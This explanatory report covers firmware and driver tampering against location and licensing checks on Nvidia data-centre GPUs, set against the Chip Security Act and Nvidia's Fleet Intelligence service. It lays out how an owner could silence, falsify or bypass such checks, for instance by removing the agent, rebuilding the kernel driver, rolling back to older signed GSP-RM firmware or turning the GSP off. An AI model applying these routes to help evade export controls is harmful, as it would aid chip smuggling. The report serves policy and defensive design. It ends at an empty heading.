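# Firmware and driver tampering against on-chip governance checks

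## What the chip checks are and who would tamper with them

A governance check is any function on or near an AI chip that reports the chip's location, identity or configuration, or that stops the chip from working without permission. Interest in these checks comes mostly from export control. The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers take them there anyway, and American lawmakers want a way to find out where the chips have gone. The chips at issue are mainly Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, which do much of the arithmetic behind AI models).

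The check runs as software on a machine owned by the party under suspicion. That owner may be able to delete the software, alter it, or reinstall an older version that lacks the check. Anyone with the administrator's password can change an ordinary program on the server, but code inside the chip can be much harder to change.

### Location, identity and permission

Delay-based location verification limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A "landmark" server, a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the round trip. The chip's reply carries proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance. If a server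 in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away (nearer 1,000 km if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is slower). Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not there.

A congested network or slow software lengthens the delay and makes the chip look further away than it is, but no change to the software can make a signal travel faster. An owner who wants to fake a nearby location therefore needs a valid reply to come from somewhere nearby, so the method depends heavily on the proof of identity. Relay attacks on the network path are a separate problem. Satellite positioning is a poor substitute because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. IAPS estimates that the method needs 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000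 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

A device proves its identity through attestation, a signed statement of which device it is and what software it has loaded. Even without any location measurement, attestation can confirm, for instance, that the thousand GPUs in a customer's inventory are the thousand that Nvidia shipped.

A usage licence goes further than a reporting design because the chip works only while it holds valid permission, whereas a chip that only sends reports stays usable if they stop. The bill now before Congress contains no licensing scheme, but Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors it, has said he will propose one in 2027, according to Infobae's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review. Under his proposal, each advanced processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

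### Firmware, drivers, hashes and signatures

A GPU sits inside a server, whose main processor runs the operating system. The driver is the software on that host computer that controls the GPU. Firmware is software that runs on small control processors inside the GPU, where it does jobs such as starting the chip and managing its power. The owner of a server can normally replace the driver as easily as any other program, but manufacturers protect firmware with digital signatures, which rely on hashes.

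A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a file containing only the word "hello" a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes a single byte, but the new fingerprint begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. A one-byte change to a firmware image of many megabytes has the same effect. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint as the original.

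The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and builds the matching public key into the chip. It combines the fingerprint of its firmware with the private key to make a signature, which it ships with the file. When the chip starts, it computes the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If the manufacturer signed "hello" and the chip receives "Hello", the chip computes 185f8db3, but the signature fits only 2cf24dba, the fingerprint of "hello", so the chip does not run the file. The owner can edit the file but cannot make a new signature for the edited version.

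Signature checks give strong but narrow protection. An owner who can replace the program that checks signatures can install one that skips the check. A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be flawed or out of date, because a version with a known vulnerability keeps its valid signature.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026 but had not yet done so. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The *Chip Security Act* page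 on wtfvote.us, an unofficial tracker, lists that vote as the latest action and shows no full House vote on the standalone bill.

The sponsors turned to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version included the Act by November, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They also said that the Act had changed little. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

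The March committee text, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The options include periodic on-site audits and location checks by ping (the timed message described above). Rehman points out that any one of them would be enough and that the Commerce Department chooses, so the Act could take effect without new code on any chip. If Commerce chooses pings, they would probably rely on existing programmable parts, since a July 2025 House draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) describes them as using "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms".

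Commerce would have a year from enactment to impose the basic requirement, and the mechanism would have to verify "to the maximum extent practicable" whether someone has diverted the chip. Stronger mechanisms could be required later, after an assessment due within two years and up to two more years to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that this could delay better mechanisms until about four years after the Act passes. She adds that periodic inspections give an owner time to move things before the auditors arrive.

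Within the same first year, Commerce would have to issue a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. That trigger is well chosen because it also covers a check that stops responding. The rule would also cover evidence of "efforts to disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent chip security mechanisms". However, it would allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, and an owner with something to hide could claim repeated faults to delay a report.

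In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Both remarks are about whether Nvidia can build a location check, and they are little evidence of whether the check would withstand an owner who wants to remove it.

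### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that could be used for these checks. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the service, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they hold and where. The service now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to the Nvidia figure in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is modest given that Nvidia, in its post on the product's general release, says its own DGX Cloud fleet alone has hundreds of thousands. Nvidia also promised to visit customer sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that it has disclosed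 no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *I need to be more careful*, 2026). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. His opening statement presented Fleet Intelligence as a new technology for detecting and preventing smuggling, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

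In its first post about the service, Nvidia described it as opt-in software that customers would install themselves to catch overheating, idle hardware and failing parts. Nvidia also denied in the post that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The design still reflects that original purpose. The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on each GPU server, using the same tools as for any other Linux software. The agent collects power draw, temperature, utilisation, errors and the state of the network links, and streams them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It only reads data and cannot change the GPU's settings. Its source code is public so that customers can see what it sends.

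An Nvidia official told reporters before the release that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers, according to TRT World. The post on the general release describes a simpler feature, a dashboard of "compute zones", which are groups of machines that the operator has enrolled at the same site. An auditor would want to know which method produced each location on the map, because a zone label may show only what the operator typed in.

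Some of the data is backed by stronger evidence. The agent can also request measurements from the GPU, which are records of its firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with its own key, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with a signed list of expected values. This process, called attestation, runs daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

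An auditor using Fleet Intelligence to check a cluster of Hopper chips currently sees only what the operator's own server has sent. This is a limitation of the product rather than the chips, since researchers have demonstrated location verification with attested identities on H100s, which belong to the Hopper generation. Vendors in a Shenzhen market were openly selling H100s in 2025, according to a New York Times report cited by Transformer.

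### The owner as adversary

Most device security protects the owner. A laptop checks the signature on its operating system, for example, to protect its administrator from a thief or malware that tries to replace the system. With a governance check, the administrator is the possible attacker, and three ordinary facts of ownership give him an advantage.

The operator has administrator rights, so he can stop, remove or rewrite any ordinary program on the host, including the driver and the monitoring agent. He also controls every cable that could carry a report out of the building. Because he has the hardware, he can open the case, rewrite a memory chip on the board or move the whole server to another country. An outside hacker has perhaps a few hours before somebody notices, but the operator can work unwatched for months or years and has spare cards to ruin while he learns.

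If the chip's design holds, the attacker does not get Nvidia's private signing key or the secret key inside each GPU. Unlike most attackers, he also needs the GPU to keep working at close to full speed, and he usually needs the same method to work on thousands of cards. A method that cripples the card, or takes a specialist a week per card, is of little use to him.

It is unclear how hard real owners would try to tamper with the checks. In Grunewald's account, a typical smuggling operation uses a shell company to import GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China in lots of anywhere from a handful to 10,000. The company then disappears. None of this involves tampering with firmware, but I don't find that very reassuring, because the smugglers had no working check to get past. Not all customers welcome scrutiny, either. Huang testified that Nvidia's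 general counsel put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States, on a no-sale list after inspectors could not get access to some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He added that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and the company says it complies with export controls.

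### Silence, false reports and removed restrictions

The verbs in the Act's tampering clause run together three aims that call for quite different skills.

Silencing a check is the easiest form of tampering. An owner can uninstall the agent or block its traffic, and the GPU keeps working because Fleet Intelligence is read-only. Firmware defences don't help much here, so enforcement depends on whether someone notices the missing reports, how long they accept excuses about a broken network, and whether they can still penalise the owner. The threat of a no-sale list is serious for a cloud company that hopes to buy next year's chips, but not for a shell company that has already dissolved.

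Making a check report something false is worth more to the owner, because a false report doesn't prompt an inspection. How hard this is depends on where the data comes from. Temperatures, inventories and zone labels pass through software on the owner's server, so the owner can write a program that sends whatever values he wants. The public source code saves him some work, but a closed program would only slow him down. To falsify signed measurements, he has to get a signing key or find a way to run altered firmware while the GPU reports the approved version. Genuine measurements are evidence only of what they cover, so passing a firmware check is no evidence that the zone label reported with it is true.

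Removing a restriction means getting a chip to work when it should not. Stopping the chip from reporting doesn't help the owner here, because a chip under a licensing design stops working without valid permission. The owner has to change the code that enforces the rule or get the chip to accept a permission that nobody granted. If that code is in the driver, he is attacking a program on his own computer. If it is in signed firmware, he has to defeat the signature check or find an older signed version without the restriction.

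## Which processors and programs run the checks

When a program trains a model on an H100, its requests pass through a library, then the operating system, then a small processor inside the GPU. Nvidia could put a governance check at any of these points, or in the firmware that starts the chip. The location determines how hard the check is for the chip's owner to remove.

### From an application to the hardware

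Suppose an AI program needs to multiply two matrices. It calls CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. CUDA's user-mode driver receives the call. This driver is a closed-source library that runs inside the program's process with no special privileges. Before any work can start, the program needs a channel (a queue for sending commands to the GPU), and the user-mode driver cannot create one alone.

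The request goes to the kernel driver, which runs in the operating system's kernel with full access to the machine. The driver does part of the job and hands the rest to the GSP (GPU System Processor), a control processor inside the GPU. The GSP's firmware, GSP-RM, then sets up the hardware.

The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* page describes two queues in memory through which the kernel driver and the GSP communicate. The driver writes a message to the command queue with the number of the function to run and its parameters. The GSP reads the message, runs the function and writes the result to the status queue. A queue entry can fill at most 16 memory pages, usually 64 kilobytes in total, so the driver splits longer messages.

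This command interface is large. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University intercepted the calls between the driver and the GSP on an H100. They decoded 1,588 command types using definitions from Nvidia's software development kit. This suggests that Nvidia could add a governance check as one more command without redesigning anything. But the code that handles these commands processes input from the owner's computer, and a mistake in it could give the owner a way into the firmware.

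Once the channel exists, the user-mode driver prepares the commands for the matrix multiplication, and the GPU's engines fetch and run them. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA's user-mode software manages most computation and data movement, and that this activity is not visible to the kernel driver. A check in GSP-RM could therefore refuse to open a channel, but it probably could not inspect each calculation later sent through it.

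A monitoring agent, such as the one in Fleet Intelligence, depends on the driver for much of its data about the GPU. For example, Nvidia's command-line tool nvidia-smi displays the version of GSP-RM in use, and a status file on the server contains the same number, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The GPU signs neither copy, so an owner who has altered the driver can make it report any version number.

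### How driver code moved into the GPU

Nvidia calls the core of its driver the Resource Manager, the "RM" in GSP-RM. It used to run entirely on the host. It now has a host part, CPU-RM, and a GPU part, GSP-RM, according to an Nvidia note quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

The GSP first appeared in the Turing generation of 2018, but its firmware reached Linux users only in 2021. In July of that year, threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021) examined one of the first copies, which had code for Turing and the next generation, Ampere. At 34 MB, the file was already big enough to hold a significant portion of the driver.

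Nvidia then switched its products over in stages:

- In the 470 series of drivers, only "a few select products" used the GSP by default, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*.
- The 510 series offered it on data-centre cards from the Turing-based T4 to the Ampere-based A100, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Driver Unlocks Performance Boosting GPU System Processor* reported.
- By the 550 series, Nvidia's list of GPUs that used it by default included the A100 and H100, as well as the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.
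- In June 2024 the 555 series made it the default on every GPU that supports it, according to UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 555.58 Stable Released! GSP Firmware Enabled by Default* (2024).

GSP-RM took over much of the host's work of starting the GPU and managing its clocks, power and temperature. Under a proposed design for Linux drivers, covered in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Exploring Ways To Better Support An Upstream Kernel Driver*, the host would still boot GSP-RM, manage the GPU's memory, submit commands and serve user programs.

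Nvidia says it made the move for speed, since code inside the GPU can reach the hardware with less delay. The move also helps governance, because code the owner could once edit on his own server now runs inside the GPU, where it loads only if Nvidia has signed it.

On some chips, however, the owner can reverse the move. Nvidia's documentation for the 575 series describes a driver setting that turns off the GSP firmware, and a check that existed only in GSP-RM would then never run. The setting doesn't help owners of Blackwell chips, because those chips work only with Nvidia's open-source kernel modules, which need the GSP.

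It is less clear whether GPUs in Hopper, the H100's generation, need the GSP on. Nvidia's older proprietary modules still support Hopper, and the documentation doesn't list any GPU that must keep the GSP on. Anyone planning to put a check in GSP-RM on Hopper should first find out whether an H100 will run without GSP-RM.

### The open kernel modules

In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of the modules that make up its Linux kernel driver, starting with the 515 series. Nvidia said that the gradual move to the GSP over the previous year had made this possible. It did not say why, but probably because much of the code it wanted to keep private was now in GSP-RM, which it distributes only as a binary. The user-mode part of CUDA also stayed closed.

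Two years later, Nvidia announced that the open modules would become the default from the 560 series. They were already the only choice for Blackwell and for Grace Hopper, which combines a Hopper GPU with Nvidia's own CPU. GPUs older than Turing cannot use them, because the open modules depend on the GSP.

Owners of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips can read, edit and rebuild the kernel driver under a licence that allows it. Nvidia's documentation includes build instructions for advanced users. Nouveau, an independent Linux driver, can also do the host's part of the work by loading and using the same GSP-RM firmware.

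Every part of Nvidia's driver has to come from the same release. Phoronix notes that Nvidia keeps no stable interface for the GSP firmware, so each new driver comes with new firmware. An owner who wants last year's GSP-RM will normally also need last year's driver. This is a modest obstacle, though the older driver may lack features that newer AI software needs.

### The firmware underneath

Other firmware must run before GSP-RM. The VBIOS, an image stored in a flash chip on the GPU board, contains startup code and configuration data. Startup firmware reads it to prepare several of the GPU's control processors before the driver loads, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page.

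Hopper and Blackwell also have an FSP (Foundation Security Processor). It starts from fixed code in the chip at power-on, without waiting for the host. It has finished starting up by the time the driver loads, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page. The driver then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware in the server's memory. The FSP verifies that piece, which in turn verifies and loads GSP-RM.

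The FSP also gives access to settings such as confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the company that hosts the server. The GPU can store these settings on the board and apply them at later startups.

SEC2 is another security processor inside the GPU. On Ampere chips, it runs an early stage of startup. On Hopper, Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that SEC2 creates the signed attestation reports and that only SEC2 can read the device's identity key. According to an Nvidia talk, the FSP handles attestation instead. Outsiders cannot check which account is right because the firmware is closed. The difference matters little to the owner, who controls neither processor.

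| Layer | Where the code is | Who can replace it | What verifies it | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agent | Server's disk | Anyone with administrator rights | Nothing in the GPU | The owner installs a new version |
| User-mode CUDA driver | Server's disk | Anyone with administrator rights | Nothing in the GPU | With a driver release |
| Kernel driver | Server's disk, with public source code | Anyone with administrator rights | Nothing in the GPU; the operating system can require signed modules, but the owner normally controls that rule | With a driver release |
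| GSP-RM | A file on the server's disk, which the driver hands to the GPU at startup | The owner, but only with another version that Nvidia has signed | Firmware inside the GPU | With a driver release |
| SEC2 firmware | On Ampere, startup code that comes with the driver; on Hopper, Nvidia has not published the details | Only Nvidia can issue new code | On Ampere, fixed code in the chip; on Hopper, an earlier link in the startup chain | On Ampere, with a driver release |
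| VBIOS | Flash chip on the GPU board | The owner can rewrite the flash chip, but the GPU may reject the result | Startup firmware checks the signed parts | Someone rewrites the flash chip |
| FSP firmware | Probably the same flash chip | The owner, but only with another version that Nvidia has signed | Fixed code in the FSP and, on some boards, a separate security chip | Someone rewrites the flash chip |
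| Fixed boot code | Permanent memory inside the GPU | Nobody | Nothing; it is the root of trust | Never |

Every update in the table needs the owner's cooperation. Nvidia could add a check to GSP-RM, but a cluster would not receive it if its owner kept the old driver.

### One location check in four places

A hypothetical check makes permission depend on the GPU's location. Once a day, it collects a random number from a landmark server, has the GPU sign it and sends it back. If the reply arrives quickly enough, the landmark returns a signed confirmation. Without that confirmation, the check stops programs from opening new channels. The owner cannot forge a reply because the GPU's signing key never leaves the chip, but in the two easiest cases he can get around the check without forging one.

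A check in the agent would have to enforce the rule from outside the driver and the GPU, perhaps by shutting down AI jobs. The owner could uninstall the agent and keep running his jobs without altering either one.

A rule enforced in the kernel driver would be a condition in the code that opens channels. To bypass it, the owner has to change that code, rebuild the module and load it in place of Nvidia's. Strong cryptography gives no protection here, because the modified module no longer requires a confirmation.

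If the governance check runs in **GSP-RM**, the owner can edit the firmware file on his disk, but the GPU won't run the edited copy. To bypass the check, he needs a flaw in the signature check, a flaw that lets him alter GSP-RM while it runs, or an older signed release that lacks the governance check. Finding a new flaw takes rare skill. Going back to an older release may take only an old installer, unless the chip blocks it. If the chip works without the GSP, he can bypass the governance check by turning the GSP off.

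Nobody can edit a check placed in fixed boot code. To defeat it, the owner would need to find a mistake in the code or physically disturb the chip as it starts. Nvidia could not repair such a mistake in chips it had already sold. Fixed boot code is poorly suited to the location check, because it runs briefly at power-on, before the driver has loaded, and cannot contact a landmark. It could verify a signed permission already stored on the board, or require later firmware that contains the location check. Nvidia also cannot add a check to the fixed boot code of existing chips, so this approach would not affect the H100s already in Shenzhen.

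For chips already in use, GSP-RM looks like the best of the four. It runs as long as the GPU is working, it controls resources that programs need, and only Nvidia can sign a new version.

### What the host can withhold

The GSP has no internet connection of its own, so in the example, the landmark's random number first reaches the server's network card. The owner's operating system and kernel driver then have to pass it to GSP-RM, and the signed reply returns the same way. The owner can delay or drop a message at any of these steps without changing any firmware. Signatures can reveal that a message was altered, but they can't prevent the owner from delaying or dropping it.

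Encrypting the traffic between the driver and the GSP does not remove this power. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 in confidential computing mode, where the driver runs inside a protected virtual machine and encrypts the contents of each command. The markers that show which queue entry comes next stay unencrypted, in memory that the host can change. The researchers concluded that a hostile host could use these markers to reorder, repeat or omit commands, but they did not report a working attack on a real job. The mode is not designed to guarantee that messages get through, because its threat model excludes denial of service.

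The researchers recommend encrypting the markers too. That would help a cloud customer who distrusts the hosting company, but the owner in a governance case usually has more control than that company, because he can run the protected virtual machine himself with his own version of the driver inside. That driver negotiates the encryption keys with the GPU, so he can leave out a command before it is encrypted.

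In normal operation, an administrator can also bypass the GSP's queues and access the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings, over the host's connection to the GPU. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million locations in the H100's 16 MB register window. About 8% returned a value and 80% returned an error. In confidential computing mode, which turns on a firewall, only 1,042 locations returned a value. They tested only reads, so the results don't show which settings a host can change. A check that relies on these registers would be safer with the firewall on, but it would have to treat a disabled firewall as a failed check, because the owner chooses the mode.

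Firmware also depends on the host for facts it cannot measure. GSP-RM cannot determine on its own which building the server is in. If it took the date from the server's clock, the owner could make one day's permission last for months by setting the clock back.

Random numbers and signatures can stop the owner from reusing an old confirmation, but GSP-RM can't use them to distinguish a blocked message from a broken cable. The check's designer has to decide how long a GPU may keep working without an answer.

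## How secure boot decides which GPU firmware may run

Secure boot makes the GPU reject an edited copy of GSP-RM. When the GPU starts, permanent code inside the chip verifies the signature on one piece of firmware. That firmware verifies the next piece, and so on until GSP-RM is running. If any step accepts an altered program, that program can skip all the later checks, so the owner needs to find only one weak step.

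Nvidia has strengthened these checks over several generations. In its post on confidential computing for the H100, Nvidia traces firmware authentication back to the V100, from the Volta generation before Turing. The V100 used AES, a cipher in which the same secret key creates and checks the proof that firmware is authentic, so a chip that can check firmware also contains the key needed to approve it. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the chip needs only the public key. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke firmware, and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip to cause an error at a chosen moment. Hopper added measured boot and a root of trust inside the GPU itself.

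### Ampere: from the boot ROM to GSP-RM

An Ampere GPU such as the A100 contains several small control processors that Nvidia calls Falcons, including the GSP and SEC2. The Linux kernel documentation page *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three security levels for the code they run. "Heavy Secure" code can reach almost everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies its signature before it starts. "Light Secure" and "Non-secure" code have fewer rights. GSP-RM is Light Secure. The host normally cannot load Light Secure code directly, so it has to start a Heavy Secure program, which then loads GSP-RM.

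The GPU starts in three steps:

1. The GSP runs FWSEC, a Heavy Secure program from the VBIOS. Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* page describes how it verifies firmware after a reset and loads it onto other processors in the GPU. FWSEC also sets up a write-protected region of GPU memory, which the host has no power to do.
2. The driver points SEC2 to a Heavy Secure program called the Booter. SEC2 copies it into its own memory, and SEC2's boot ROM (the permanent code in the processor) verifies the signature.
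3. The Booter verifies GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP. The method is the same as in the previous step, except that the Booter does the calculation instead of the boot ROM.

The owner's driver takes part in every step. It finds the files, sets up the processors and starts them, but it does not decide whether a signature is valid. An owner who rewrites the driver can therefore send the wrong file or no file, but the GPU will not run his own version of GSP-RM in either case.

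The same rule about security levels applies to Nvidia's firmware. Once GSP-RM is running, SEC2 needs a new Light Secure program, which GSP-RM does not have the rights to load. The GSP therefore pauses GSP-RM and runs a Heavy Secure program supplied by the driver. That program loads SEC2's new firmware, and the GSP then resumes GSP-RM. A programming mistake in any such handover could give the owner access.

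Turing and Ada chips start through SEC2, as Ampere chips do, while Hopper and Blackwell chips take a separate path. Both paths appear in a 2026 patch by John Hubbard of Nvidia for nova-core, a new open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs.

### Hopper and Blackwell: from the FSP to GSP-RM

On some Hopper boards, a chip outside the GPU performs the first check. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* gives the order as an external root of trust "if present", then the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. Gu and colleagues attribute the reply to an Nvidia engineer and identify the external chip as Microchip's CEC1736. The CEC1736 controls the board's flash memory, including updates to it, and authenticates the FSP's firmware before loading it. The FSP's boot ROM then authenticates that firmware again.

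For a governance check, the FSP's boot ROM matters more than the external chip, although the engineer considers the external chip more fundamental because it starts first. An owner can reach a separate chip on the circuit board with ordinary electronics tools, but the FSP is inside the GPU. If the owner replaced the external chip, or bought a board without one, the FSP would still reject altered firmware.

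Once the FSP is running, the driver sends it the location of GSP-FMC (first mutable code), the first replaceable program in the GSP's startup. The FSP copies GSP-FMC out of the server's memory, verifies its signature and lets it run. GSP-FMC then reserves some GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it, verifies that copy and starts it.

At both of these steps, the GPU copies the file before checking it, because the original is in ordinary server memory, which the owner can change at any time. If the GPU checked the original and copied it afterwards, the owner could supply Nvidia's file for the check and replace it with another before the copy was made. Checking the copy ensures that the GPU runs the same file it checked.

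Hopper and Blackwell no longer use the Ampere procedure with FWSEC and the Booter. Linux kernel documentation describes no role for SEC2 in starting the GSP on Hopper or Blackwell. But Gu and colleagues concluded from Nvidia's driver code that SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. If they are right, Blackwell has two ways to start the GSP, and Nvidia has to secure both.

The following table describes each check. "Not named" means that neither the kernel documentation nor Gu and colleagues identify the hash function or the key.

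| Generation | Firmware | What verifies it | Hash and key | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | FWSEC | The GSP's boot ROM | Not named | FWSEC does not run, so the protected memory region is missing |
| Ampere | Booter | SEC2's boot ROM | Not named | SEC2 does not run the Booter, so nothing loads GSP-RM |
| Ampere | GSP-RM | The Booter | Not named | GSP-RM does not start |
| Hopper and Blackwell | FSP firmware | The external chip, where fitted, then the FSP's boot ROM | Not named | The FSP does not report success, and the driver stops waiting |
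| Hopper and Blackwell | GSP-FMC | The FSP | SHA-384 and an RSA-3K public key that the driver supplies | The FSP does not run GSP-FMC and returns an error |
| Hopper and Blackwell | GSP-RM | GSP-FMC | Not named | GSP-RM does not start |

Code that Nvidia (2026) contributed to the nova-core driver gives up if the FSP does not finish starting within five seconds or answers a later message with an error. An owner could delete both checks from the driver, but after either failure the GPU would still have no running GSP-RM.

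A licensing design would also need the chip to be useless without GSP-RM, and a chip does not meet that requirement if its owner can turn the GSP off.

### The message from the driver to the FSP

The driver hands over GSP-FMC in what Nvidia calls a Chain of Trust message. It contains:

- the address of the GSP-FMC image in the server's memory;
- a SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature, which the driver takes from the firmware file;
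- the position and size of a reserved region in the GPU's memory;
- the address of a set of startup parameters for the GSP.

SHA-384 works like the SHA-256 function described earlier but gives a longer fingerprint of 384 bits, or 48 bytes. RSA-3K is the RSA signature method with a 3,072-bit key. The Linux kernel source code reserves 384 bytes (3,072 bits) each for the public key and the signature.

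An example with tiny numbers shows how RSA signatures work. Suppose Nvidia's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the fingerprint of its firmware is 4. To sign, Nvidia raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. To verify, the chip raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 4. That matches the fingerprint, so the signature is good. If the owner edits the firmware and its fingerprint becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, which doesn't match, so the chip rejects the file.

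Anyone who can split 33 into 3 times 11 can work out the private key. In a real 3,072-bit key, the number to split has about 925 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to split it. A comment in the kernel code allows for the possibility that some keys may be shorter. Tabi (2026), replying on the kernel developers' mailing list, guessed that these might be 2,048-bit keys, which are also beyond any publicly known attack.

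The hash in the message comes from the owner's driver, so the FSP has to hash the image it copied and check that the two match. Otherwise the owner could send Nvidia's genuine hash and signature with an altered image. The kernel documentation describes the signature check but not this comparison. Nvidia probably includes it, since leaving it out would be an elementary mistake.

The startup parameters are a more realistic concern. The driver writes them each time it starts the GPU, so Nvidia cannot have signed them in advance. GSP-FMC is genuine Nvidia code, but it first reads values that the owner may have chosen, including memory addresses and sizes. It must handle malicious values safely, which its signature does not guarantee.

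### What ties the public key to the chip

A signature check can't stop the owner from running altered firmware if he can choose the public key. He could create his own key pair, sign an altered GSP-FMC with the private key, and send the FSP the altered image with the public key. The hash, key and signature would all match. To prevent this, the FSP must compare the public key with something the owner cannot change.

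The kernel documentation does not identify that anchor. It describes only how the FSP verifies the signature against the key in the message. The Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) mentions a "key fused onto the GPU" in a sentence about verifying both the GPU's identity and its firmware. However, this may refer to the private identity key in each H100's fuses, which the GPU uses for attestation. That key distinguishes one GPU from another, and the FSP could not use it to determine which public key belongs to Nvidia's firmware signers.

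Nvidia documents the anchor more clearly for Jetson Thor, its small computer for robots and other devices. According to Nvidia's *Secure Boot* page, Jetson Thor supports 16 public keys, and a fuse stores a single hash of all of them. The private key paired with any of the 16 can sign startup firmware, and the first 15 public keys can be revoked. If the private key for one of those 15 were stolen, revoking its public key would make the stolen key useless on that device without disabling the others.

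A driver would supply the key because the chip's fuses store only a hash of it. Fuses take up space on the chip and can never be rewritten, and a SHA-384 hash needs only 48 bytes, while the full 3,072-bit key needs 384. The chip can accept the key from anyone, compute its hash and compare the result with the one in the fuses. The owner gains nothing by supplying a different key, because its hash will not match.

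The FSP probably does something similar. The expected hash could be in a fuse, in the boot ROM, or in the FSP's own firmware, which the boot ROM has already verified. Without such an anchor, anybody could sign firmware for an H100, and Nvidia's claim that its GPUs run only firmware it has signed would be false. But neither the kernel documentation nor the white paper shows where the anchor is. Anyone relying on a check in GSP-RM should ask Nvidia where it is and have an independent laboratory check the answer.

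### AMD and other chipmakers

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own processors. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, publishes Caliptra's specification and code. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that license their contributions to the specification, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2025).

Caliptra's boot ROM receives a firmware package that includes the manufacturer's public keys. According to the CHIPS Alliance's ROM documentation, the ROM hashes the key descriptions and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses. If they differ, the boot fails. The package carries keys for two kinds of signature, an elliptic-curve method now in common use and a newer one that should withstand quantum computers. RSA lacks this quantum resistance, which could matter for a chip that has to enforce a rule for many years.

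The Caliptra specification, which AMD and Nvidia helped write, shows that both companies know how to make a chip verify a key that arrives with the firmware. But their involvement is not evidence that any particular AMD accelerator or Nvidia GPU contains Caliptra. A regulator who wants to put a governance check on AMD's chips would need AMD to document the whole startup chain for each product, including where it stores the key and which processor makes each decision. A signature has the same limits whichever company makes the chip.

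### What a valid signature proves

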